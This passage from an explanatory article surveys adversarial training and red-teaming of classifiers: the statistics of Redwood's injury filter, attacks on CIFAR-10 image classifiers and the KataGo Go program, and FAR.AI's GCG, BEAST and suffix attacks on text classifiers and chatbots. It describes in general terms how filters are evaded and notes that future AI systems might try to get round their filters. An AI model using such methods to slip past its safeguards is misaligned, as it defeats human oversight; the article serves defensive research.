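The correction gives 0.0030% for the baseline and 0.0022% for the final classifier. Each had two misses, so the whole difference comes from which scenes the misses happened to fall in. On average the weights in the denominator add up to about the size of the whole test set, so the baseline's misses must have had a combined weight of about 3 and the final classifier's about 2.2. When Redwood announced the project, it reported 0.003% without adversarial training and 0.002% with it, and said the error bars were large. In the comments, dmz described filtering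 as an improvement from 2.4% to 0.002%, where 0.002% is the final classifier's figure.

### What the strict threshold achieved

Results for all four classifiers, which the team tested on the same snippets, show how little changed from round to round.

| Classifier | Threshold | Misses among 2,447 injuries | Harmless snippets blocked | Estimated failure rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
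| Baseline | 0.0017 | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% |
| After round 1 | 0.0021 | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% |
| After round 2 | 0.0017 | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% |
| After round 3 | 0.0018 | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% |

The baseline classifier had already produced nearly all of the fall in the injury rate. This was partly due to which snippets it blocked, since blocking a quarter of them at random would have left the rate at 2.4%. Ordinary training had made it fairly good at detecting injuries, and the strict threshold let the team block any snippet it did not rate as almost certainly safe. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to the threshold and say that this approach would need testing on more open-ended tasks.

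Filtering required more extra generation in use than the table suggests. The classifiers rejected 50 to 60% of the generator's proposed sentences, because a violent scene can require many proposals before one passes, so the generator had to write two or more sentences for each one it delivered. Raters still preferred the filtered sentence about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

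dmz later wrote that adversarial training had not reduced the random failure rate. The counts of two and three misses are too small to establish even that. Suppose that the three rounds had really halved the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the team would have needed a test in which the baseline missed about 46 injuries and the final classifier about 23. At two misses per 100,000 snippets, that means around 2.3 million labelled snippets. Redwood estimated that labelling 30,000 would cost about $10,000, so the bill would have been over $750,000.

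Looser thresholds give better evidence because every classifier misses more injuries at them, so chance matters less. Ziegler and colleagues compared the four classifiers at 20 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.1 and saw no meaningful difference. They would probably have seen a large improvement on ordinary stories, but they could have missed a modest one at the threshold in use.

### How much two misses can establish

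An exact 95% interval contains every true rate at which a result like the observed one would not be too surprising. For two misses in 2,447, the upper limit is the rate $p$ at which two or fewer misses would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{2447}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{2447-i}=0.025$$

The upper limit on the baseline's miss rate is about 0.29%. The lower limit is about 0.01%, the rate at which two or more misses would happen 2.5% of the time. So the baseline may miss as many as one injury in 340 or as few as one in 10,000, and the test can't distinguish between them.

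Ziegler and colleagues calculated an interval of 0 to 0.007% for the failure rate after filtering. They used the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing data, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. The interval reaches zero, even though the test found two misses, because about 13% of such samples contain neither of them. The bootstrap also can't produce a kind of miss that is absent from the data. The weights make this worse because they ranged from 1 to 100, and one more miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the baseline's estimate from 0.003% to about 0.1%. Ziegler and colleagues thought it likely that they had overlooked a few heavily weighted misses, and warned that the true rate could be substantially higher than they reported.

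Possible labelling errors make the failure rate more uncertain. The two labellers disagreed on 391 of the test snippets, and a more trusted person settled each case. If that person wrongly called just four of those snippets harmless, and the classifier accepted all four, the true number of misses would be six instead of two. This may well not have happened, since such a strict threshold would block many of the doubtful snippets. But the accuracy of the labels still limits how accurately anyone can measure a rate of a few in 100,000.

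Finding no misses at all would not have settled the matter, because a clean test, like the carmaker's faultless test drives, only puts a ceiling on the failure rate. The ceiling is the rate $p$ at which $n$ independent trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If Ziegler and colleagues had found no misses in about 72,700 accepted snippets, the statistical rule of three would have let them say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below roughly 0.004%. That is higher than the 0.003% they published, so they were right to describe their estimate as near the limit of what they could measure. To demonstrate a rate below 0.001%, which is one way to read the target of 99.999% reliability, they would have needed 300,000 accepted snippets without a miss.

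Even a failure rate of 0.003% would produce about 3,000 sentences describing injuries if the filtered generator wrote 100 million sentences. The exact confidence interval runs from about 330 to 9,900, treating the accepted snippets as a simple random sample. An operator would need a rate below one in 100 million to expect fewer than one such sentence, and showing that rate by the rule of three would take 300 million trials without a failure. Labelling those trials would cost about $100 million at Redwood's prices, and people would have to check three times as many sentences as the system would write.

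These totals depend on how often the generator produces an injury before filtering. If only one sentence in a million were forbidden and the filter still missed 0.08% of forbidden sentences, 100 million sentences would contain about 100 forbidden ones, and most likely none would get through. The 0.08% is therefore a better guide than the 0.003% to how the filter might perform elsewhere, although it too could change with a different kind of text.

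### Repeated attempts

Someone who wants forbidden text will not submit a random mixture of harmless and forbidden requests. If every attempt is forbidden and each has an independent chance $p$ of getting through, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For the injury classifier, $p$ is the share of injuries that it misses, so the interval above gives three plausible values.

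| Attempts | If p is 0.01% | If p is 0.08% | If p is 0.29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 56% | 95% |

The formula assumes that a person keeps trying new forbidden texts and learns nothing from the failures. It overestimates the risk from someone who sends the same text a thousand times, because the classifier will give it the same score each time. It greatly underestimates the risk from someone who watches the score and keeps whatever lowers it, as Redwood's contractors did. Their later attempts were much more likely to succeed than their first ones.

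### Random sampling and deliberate search

The random failure rate is an average over ordinary inputs:

$$r=\sum_{x}P(x)\,m(x)$$

$P(x)$ is the probability that the input $x$ appears in ordinary use, and $m(x)$ is 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 otherwise. An attacker needs only one $x$ with $m(x)=1$, however small $P(x)$ is. Fan fiction writers will practically never produce the sentence about exploding eyes that ends in patrol vehicles, so missing it adds almost nothing to $r$. A classifier could have millions of such misses and still have none in 100,033 random snippets. A developer could also remove many of them without changing the measured rate, which is one reason attack times could double while the random failure rate stayed about the same.

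Redwood estimated that, at a failure rate of 0.003%, a tester would have to sample and label about 30,000 snippets, for about $10,000, to find one miss by the baseline classifier. A success with the rewriting tool cost $8. Redwood presented this thousandfold difference as evidence that its attack was strong.

A reader objected that the comparison was unfair because contractors without the tool would also find misses far faster than random sampling would. dmz agreed. At the same pay, the 20 minutes that contractors needed without the tool would cost about $12. So the tool accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of about 800 comes from having a person deliberately look for a miss. The objection refutes the claim about the tool, but it makes the random failure rate look even less informative, since anyone willing to spend 20 minutes could find a miss, while random sampling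 would take 30,000 labels to find one.

The ratio is still not a clean measure of risk to the whole system, because contractors could write the final sentence themselves, including sentences the generator would hardly ever propose. Ziegler and colleagues allowed this partly for convenience and partly because they expected future AI systems might try to get around their filters. An outsider using the story generator would control only the opening and would have to get the generator to write an injury that the classifier missed, which is presumably harder. A filter on users' messages lacks this protection because users write all of its input.

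The numbers are easy to confuse, as the discussion of the announcement shows. One reader asked how the attack could have become only twice as hard when the project had achieved three orders of magnitude. Another explained that this was the gap between random sampling and search with the tool, while dmz took it to mean the fall in the injury rate from filtering. Both ratios happen to be around 1,000, and neither measures the effect of adversarial training.

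### Estimating failures too rare to sample

One commenter proposed choosing a task on which false positives matter as much as misses. Developers could not then rely on a very strict threshold to avoid misses, so misses would be more common and two classifiers could be compared on an ordinary test set. dmz thought this might have been wise for the injury project, but for future work he was more excited about techniques that could sample errors even when they are extremely rare.

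Testers can estimate how often rare errors occur by extrapolating from more common ones. They can count misses at thresholds of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, where there are enough to count, and extend the curve down to 0.002. This works if the rarest misses are more extreme versions of the common ones. But some injuries may get very low scores for an unrelated reason, such as a phrase the classifier has never learned. The extrapolation would then fail, because those injuries add almost nothing to the measured part of the curve.

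Importance sampling avoids the extrapolation by testing where failures seem likely and correcting for the bias afterwards. Suppose a tester can pick out the 1% of stories with the most violent openings, and this group contains half of all misses. Labelling only stories from the group finds misses 50 times as fast as labelling stories at random. To get the overall rate, the tester multiplies the group's miss rate by 1% and adds an estimate of the contribution from the other 99% of stories. That estimate still has to come from sampling, and misses there are about half as common as they are across all stories. As with the search for the humanoid's falls, unexpected failures remain about as hard to find as before.

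Ziegler and colleagues suggest adapting a method from a 2018 paper by Webb and colleagues, adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Applied to the injury classifier, it might go like this:

1. Draw 1,000 injurious snippets at random and score them.
2. Keep the 100 with the lowest scores, which are the closest to being misses.
3. Make small random changes to these until there are 1,000 again, discarding any change that raises the score above the worst of the 100 or removes the injury.
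4. Repeat until the lowest-scoring tenth are all below the threshold.

Each round reaches snippets about ten times as rare as the last, so five rounds can estimate a probability of about one in 100,000 from several thousand snippets. Direct sampling would need hundreds of thousands. The random changes have to follow the distribution of ordinary stories, or the result will be the rate for some other kind of text. They also have to leave enough variety among the surviving snippets, because 1,000 near-copies of one snippet provide little information about the rest.

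The third step is the difficult one for injuries. A computer can easily score a million altered snippets, but somebody still has to check that each one describes an injury. If people do the checking, the method needs new labels in every round. If another classifier does it, its mistakes will accumulate among the snippets the procedure keeps, because the procedure keeps the lowest-scoring snippets, and those that no longer describe an injury score very low.

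## Image classifiers and a Go program after years of adversarial training

Redwood had to pay people to check every attack on its injury filter. Researchers who study small changes to images can label their attacks by computer, and they have been training image classifiers on them for over a decade. If adversarial training were limited only by a shortage of examples, these classifiers should have very few failures left.

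Most of this work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and horses. Researchers hold back 10,000 for testing. Under the standard threat model, the attacker knows the classifier's weights and can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

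### An attack inside the training loop

The earliest adversarial training used a one-step attack, which calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, then moves every value in that direction by the full permitted amount. Mądry and colleagues found that, at this limit, training on such images gave no protection against stronger attacks. The one-step attack produced such a narrow range of changes that the network learned to recognise them. dmz suspected that Redwood's classifier had done something similar with the prose of Redwood's contractors.

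Mądry and colleagues trained instead on projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated search that they used for the inner part of their formula. For CIFAR-10, the search shifted each colour value by a random amount within the limit, then made seven moves of 2 in whichever direction raised the loss. In symbols, each move is

$$x_{t+1}=\text{clip}\big(x_t+2\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(w,x_t,y))\big)$$

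where $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss, "sign" keeps only its direction for each colour value, and "clip" brings back any value that is now more than 8 from the original. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label. The next time that image comes up, the attack starts afresh against the network's current weights. Redwood retrained its classifier only three times, whereas this network faces new attacks at every update.

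Later researchers commonly used ten steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a training update with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Mądry and colleagues' network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 45.8% of images after a 20-step attack. An ordinarily trained network of the same design got 95.2% of unaltered images right, but attacks like this fool such networks nearly every time. Network size had a large effect, and very small networks sometimes learned nothing from the attacks and put every image in the same class. On the easier task of recognising handwritten digits, accuracy under attack reached 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", but they expected larger networks to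 improve it and invited other researchers to attack their trained networks.

### Defences that only hid their failures

Other defences of the period had much better reported results. Many of them made gradients useless, for example by rounding or randomising the input. PGD relies on gradients, so it found few failures, but an attacker who searched differently could still find them. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading conference, found that seven depended on this effect, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues overcame all 13 of the newer defences they examined, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

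Adversarial training with PGD held up much better. Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks published in 2020, which counts an image as a failure if any of the four succeeds. On this tougher test, Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44%, less than two points below the figure they reported. One reason is that adversarial training changes only the network's weights and adds nothing that might mislead an attack, so the gradients still point towards the network's failures. PGD training also uses a strong attack, so the network can't bring its loss down just by resisting weak ones.

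The developers of PGD training had also claimed less for it, since more than half of the attacked images still fooled the network. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, several later papers found that PGD training mainly protects a network against the types of attack used in training.

The many broken defences left researchers unsure which ones to trust. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up to test defences in a uniform way, there are more than 3,000 papers on the subject and it is often unclear which approaches really work. The leaderboard runs AutoAttack on every entry, accepts attacks that outsiders design for a particular defence, and lists the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated.

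### From 44% to 74%

| Year | What was new | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD inside the training loop | 44% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 59.5% |
| 2023 | Tens of millions of synthetic images | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Changes to the network's design | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a better balance of network size and data | 73.7% |

Much of the improvement since 2017 has come from training on more images, most recently ones produced by image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues set the record in 2024 and still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks their network first. Of the 10,000 test images, 2,629 still fool it. That is about half as many as in 2017, but far too many for a classifier for which a single miss is unacceptable.

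MeanSparse, a later method, at first seemed to do better. It takes a network that has already had adversarial training and removes small variations in its internal signals. Applied to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that accounted for the added step lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, where MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% after a further attack, compared with 42.66% for the original network. AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of both modified networks by about two points, a smaller error than the ones that had made earlier defences look effective.

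Adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. The record network labels 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly, while the best classifiers without such training get nearly all of them right. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, so *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with undefended ones of the same design. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate. In a chatbot's filter, some of those extra mistakes would block harmless questions.

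### How much more computing power would help

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 classifiers, varying their size, the amount of data and the number of attack steps, among other things. They then fitted a curve to the best result at each level of computation $C$:

$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)} = 50.86\times C^{0.01}$$

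Ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023. A classifier at 60% would rise to about 61.4%, while its training would use roughly nine times as much electricity. Raising accuracy from 60% to 90% would take about $10^{17}$ times as much computation. This estimate is very uncertain because the exponent is rounded to one digit, but even an exponent of 0.015 would mean a factor of about 500 billion.

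This curve probably understates the benefit of scaling. The best of the 320 classifiers reached only 60.14%, when the record was 71%. Debenedetti and colleagues also failed to reproduce a published result of 63.58%, getting 59.92% from what they believed was the same recipe. They used at most a million synthetic images, and found that additional computation helped more when they had more data.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained over 200 networks on up to 100 million synthetic images each, or 300 million in one case. They modelled the loss as depending on the number of weights $N$ and the number of training images $D$. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, their fitted law would be

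$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but the 0.48 remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses into accuracies with a second fitted formula, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L. At a loss of 0.48 this gives about 90%, the highest accuracy the model predicts with unlimited computation. With synthetic images of the quality they had, the constant is about 0.56 and the maximum accuracy about 84%.

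The law was useful even at scores well below the ceiling, because it indicated that earlier researchers had been training networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to train a network with 79 million weights that scored about a point higher than an earlier leader with 267 million weights, with the same amount of training computation. On Debenedetti and colleagues' curve, an improvement of that size would take roughly three and a half to four times as much computation.

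By the same law, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the best chips of 2024 would need 3,000 years to do this. Their record network needed somewhat over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extends the curve nearly a billionfold beyond anything they trained, and the exact figure means little. It also assumes that methods stay the same. They conclude that progress will have to come from better training algorithms and network designs, because relying on more computation alone would be impractical.

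Another possibility is to use more computation when the model answers instead of during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports large gains in robustness from relatively little extra computation. But most of the tests used smaller models that handle both images and text, and the proposed explanation requires that training has already prepared the model to use the extra computation. No comparable method has yet improved the CIFAR-10 record.

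### Attacked images that also mislead people

If a change of 8 in 255 never alters what a picture shows, a perfect classifier should score 100%, so the predicted ceiling of 90% is odd. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their research team and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network.

People were also less accurate on the attacked images, by an average of 25 percentage points compared with the same photographs before the attack. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges, or one confident human, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Most of those were hard to make out, but in 39% of them the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. For example, one photograph of a horse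 had come to look like a dog.

Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, so some of the apparent failures were faults in the test. The network still misclassified about one in five of the remaining images. These were real failures, because people could usually tell what the images showed.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 90.46% on the full attacked test set, close to the ceiling in their law. They assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right. The estimate also comes from only three people, and it measures how well they handle attacks aimed at a machine. Nobody searched for the changes that would best fool these people, so the 90.46% isn't comparable to the network's robust accuracy of 73.71%. The close match with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck.

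Redwood had the same difficulty with its borderline injuries. Bartoldson and colleagues also found early signs that the attacks used in training can produce invalid images, and training on these may make a classifier learn the wrong thing. An attacker trying to get weapons instructions past a filter gains nothing by rewriting them until they are no longer instructions.

### The Go program that loses to bad players

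The rules of the board game Go determine the winner, so nobody has to judge whether an attack worked. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of the experiments below, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

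In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, though it loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger in time, whereas an amateur would capture the small group first. KataGo still lost 72% of games when allowed ten million search visits per move.

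In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attacking programs to beat each one. The attacking programs could query KataGo's network without limit but could not see its weights.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from hand-made positions that contained the ring trap. The resulting versions defended well against Wang and colleagues' attacker, but retraining the attacker produced new forms of the trap that worked. Another attacker found a different weakness. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. The developer added positions from both new attacks to the practice games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which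 built a larger, longer ring and beat the updated program.

For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds of adversarial training themselves. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. After each round, KataGo used a moderate amount of search to beat the attacker it had just trained against in more than 95% of games, and it could still beat earlier attackers. But the final attacker, and others trained separately, could still beat KataGo.

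The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that large rings might be hard for it to assess because its convolutional network builds up information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. This program was also vulnerable to the ring trap, and it lost 2.5% of games even to Wang and colleagues' original attacker, which had never played against it.

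| Program under attack | New attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Stone-gift trap | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring trap | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring trap | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring trap | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
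| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits, so every program in the table except the vision transformer played well above human level. The vision transformer needed far more search to reach the level of top human players. The high relative compute listed for its attacker is misleading, because most of it went into training Wang and colleagues' original attacker, from which the new one started.

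The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched more. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help it. The undefended program lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits, so this is a large improvement. But the ninth-round attacker still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Adversarial training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. When the versions from before and after the nine rounds played each other at 4,096 visits, the earlier version won 66% of games.

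The percentages in the last column understate how much computation the attacks took relative to the defence, because most of the program's computation went into learning Go. The nine rounds added about 6,600 days of work on a single graphics processor, including training the attackers. The separately trained attacker still took only about 1,400 days, roughly a fifth as much, but it worked only against a program with limited search.

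Tseng and colleagues report that the defender used 18 times as much computation to find attacks as to train KataGo to resist them. They therefore think that adversarial training might work if someone found a way to generate varied attacks with much less computation. The obstacle is that KataGo learned so little from each attack. The successful ring traps look much alike to a person, and the same response defeats them all, but training against one variant barely helped KataGo against the next. This is the unfavourable case for the defender in Anderson's comparison, where fixing one bug leaves most of the others in place.

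### What Go can and cannot tell us about classifiers

Adversarial training should have been easy in Go, because the attacker can choose only legal moves and the defender can get more correctly labelled examples by playing more games. KataGo was also far more capable than Redwood's small injury classifier, which dmz thought was not smart enough to learn from its adversarial examples. The Go results are therefore evidence that very good average performance is not enough to make a classifier robust.

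These results are weaker evidence about why a particular classifier fails. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the ring weakness, since a program that only plays itself may never meet an opponent that sets the trap. A text classifier instead learns from labelled examples, and may be built from a language model trained on many forms of text about its subject. An operator can also give a language model written instructions about what to block, while KataGo cannot use a written explanation of the ring trap.

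A filter's operator can also set a strict threshold and block anything doubtful, an option KataGo lacked because it had to pick a move in every position. Tseng and colleagues' attackers practised against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they needed, but a company might ban someone who practised on its filter, or retrain the filter before they finished. Tseng and colleagues suggest studying defences like these, which adapt while the attacker is still learning.

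In other respects, a filter is harder to defend than a Go program. Losing only 4% of games to its worst opponent is a good result for a Go program, but a filter that misses 4% of an attacker's attempts will probably let something through within a few dozen tries. Finding the Go attacks took hundreds or thousands of processor-days, but a human expert could then carry out several of them by hand, so later attackers didn't need to repeat the search.

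## Text classifiers: what attack and defence each cost as models grow

Tseng and colleagues worked out the resources needed to attack a few versions of a Go program. Learning whether attackers or defenders gain as both use more resources requires varying the amount each uses, preferably across models of many sizes. Howe and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, did this for text classifiers.

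### Six tasks and three attacks

The team built its classifiers from two families of freely available language models. The ten Pythia models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text, so they differ mainly in size, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers. The Qwen2.5 models, used in sizes from 500 million to 14 billion parameters, are newer and much stronger for their size. The team trained each model on 20,000 labelled examples of a task. The table gives the lowest accuracy the team recorded for the smallest and largest Pythia models before any attack.

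| Task | What the classifier decides | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86% | 96% |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59% | 69% |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
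| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 88% | 96% |

None of these classifiers filters dangerous requests. The closest task is Harmless, on which even the best models were right less than 75% of the time.

Each attack added a short string of tokens to the input, normally at the end. The attacks differed in what the attacker had to know:

- **RandomToken** tries random strings until one works. The attacker only needs to see the classifier's decision.
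- **BEAST** builds a string one token at a time and keeps the versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The attacker needs the classifier's scores but not its weights.
- **GCG** uses gradients to improve a string step by step, so the attacker needs the weights.

Howe and colleagues assumed that the added string never changed the correct answer. The rules of PasswordMatch and WordLength guarantee this, and the team checked samples from the other tasks by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier was right before the string was added and wrong afterwards. False alarms, such as flagging an ordinary email as spam, therefore count the same as misses, such as letting spam through.

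### Larger models without adversarial training

Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect classifiers from attack. On film reviews, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the WordLength task. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attack somewhat better on film reviews and the Harmless task, but not on spam.

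The team also tested Qwen2.5 chatbots, which can refuse harmful questions. Each larger model resisted attacks better than the next smaller one. Unlike the classifiers, these chatbots had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues think the larger ones had learned more from it.

The attacker's side was much more regular. More computation steadily raised the attack success rate, and the relationship was close to a straight line on suitable axes:

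$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\,\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

Here $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the attacker's computation, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given classifier and attack. The fraction on the left is the odds of success. If $a$ were 1, ten times as much computation would multiply the odds by ten, taking an attacker from a 1% success rate to about 9%, then 50%, then 91%. With a smaller $a$, each tenfold increase raises the odds by less. In a talk called *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, said that larger models tended to start with a lower success rate and have a shallower slope. This was usually true, but on WordLength, for example, larger Pythia models typically had steeper slopes.

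Another reason larger models take more computation to attack is that every step of an attack involves running the classifier, and running a model with ten times as many parameters takes about ten times as much computation. Attacks on larger Pythia models also needed more steps. For Qwen2.5, the number of steps was similar at every size, so the increase came from the computation needed for each step.

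### What the rounds of training achieved

Howe and colleagues then adversarially trained Pythia classifiers of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 classifiers of up to 7 billion. Each round added 200 new attacks to the pool of earlier ones. From the fourth round on, up to 800 of the 1,000 training examples came from that pool, with sampling that favoured recent attacks and those hardest for the classifier. Attacks of the original strength hardly ever succeeded in the later rounds, so the researchers strengthened them by raising the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64 over the course of training.

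On several tasks, adversarial training cut attack success from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and more training brought it below 5% at every model size. The protection also held when the team doubled the number of attack steps to 128.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, which fits Ziegler's expectation that they would learn more from each adversarial example. But each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. Small and large models improved in about the same proportion, so a large model that started with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it.

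The attack and the defence both used little computation. On spam, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training computation succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest model, the attack takes about $2\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per email. A processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations a second would need three and a half minutes to attack one email and 35 minutes to do the adversarial training.

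The defender therefore used only as much compute as ten attacks on single emails. The defender trains a classifier once and may use it to check millions of messages, whereas this attacker has to run a new search for every message. An attacker with a universal jailbreak could avoid most of that compute by searching once and reusing the result. Howe and colleagues ran GCG separately on each input, so their figures do not account for such reuse.

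### Attacks that the classifiers had not trained on

A company seldom knows in advance which attack it will face. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on one attack and tested them on another to see how far the protection carried over.

| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | BEAST | Protection carried over at every size |
| RandomToken | GCG | Small models improved from over 95% attack success to under 75%, and large models gained less |
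| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the front | Protection did not reliably carry over at any size |

The last result is the most worrying because moving the string to the front of the message was enough to defeat the training, even though the attack and the string's length were unchanged. The classifiers may have learned partly to distrust odd text near the end of a message. dmz similarly suspected that Redwood's classifier had learned the style of the attacks. The front-of-message test took a lot of compute, and the team ran it only once per model, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

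Larger models did better when the string moved only a short way, which is encouraging because it suggests that they learned something more general. Still larger models might also handle a string at the front. But the RandomToken result shows that size does not always help a classifier generalise. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple rule about unexpected endings, which improved on their very poor starting point but would have helped larger models little.

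A defender could also block text that looks like gibberish. The usual measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. Howe and colleagues tried this on 21 messages attacked with BEAST. The attack raised the average perplexity of only nine, and perplexity varied so much among ordinary messages that any cut-off would have caused many mistakes. They concluded that such a filter might help alongside other defences but not by itself.

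### Who gains when both sides spend more

For each classifier, Howe and colleagues plotted the defender's computation on adversarial training against the computation that an attacker needs for a 2% chance of success on a single input. On logarithmic axes, the points for each model lay close to a line. If $D$ is the defender's computation and $A$ the attacker's, a straight line means that

$$A=kD^{s}$$

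where $k$ is a constant and $s$ is the slope. Doubling $D$ multiplies $A$ by $2^s$. The defender's spending divided by the attacker's, the ratio that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, is then

$$\frac{D}{A}=\frac{D^{1-s}}{k}$$

If $s$ is below 1, this ratio rises as the defender spends more, so the attacker gains ground. If $s$ is above 1, the ratio falls and the defender gains. These slopes are illustrative:

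| Defender's computation multiplied by | Attack cost multiplied by, if s = 0.5 | If s = 1 | If s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

In every model the team studied, $s$ was below 1. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 and both sides double their computation. The attacker now needs about 1.4 times as much computation as before to keep a 2% chance of success, but has twice as much. If the odds of success rise in proportion to computation, the chance becomes about 2.8%. An attacker who keeps pace with the defender therefore succeeds more often than before, even though the old success rate now takes more computation to reach.

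The slope was even lower when the attacker used BEAST or placed the string 90% of the way through the message, because the classifier had not trained against either. The BEAST result matters for companies that keep their weights secret, because outsiders can't use GCG directly but can use BEAST if the system reveals its scores.

Adversarial training can be worth paying for even when the slope is below 1. If an attack costs $100 and is worth $150 to the attacker, a defender who raises the cost to $200 has made it unprofitable. But the slope determines how expensive further progress will be. With $s=0.5$, making an attack a thousand times more expensive would take a million times as much adversarial training.

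### Whether larger models would reverse the balance

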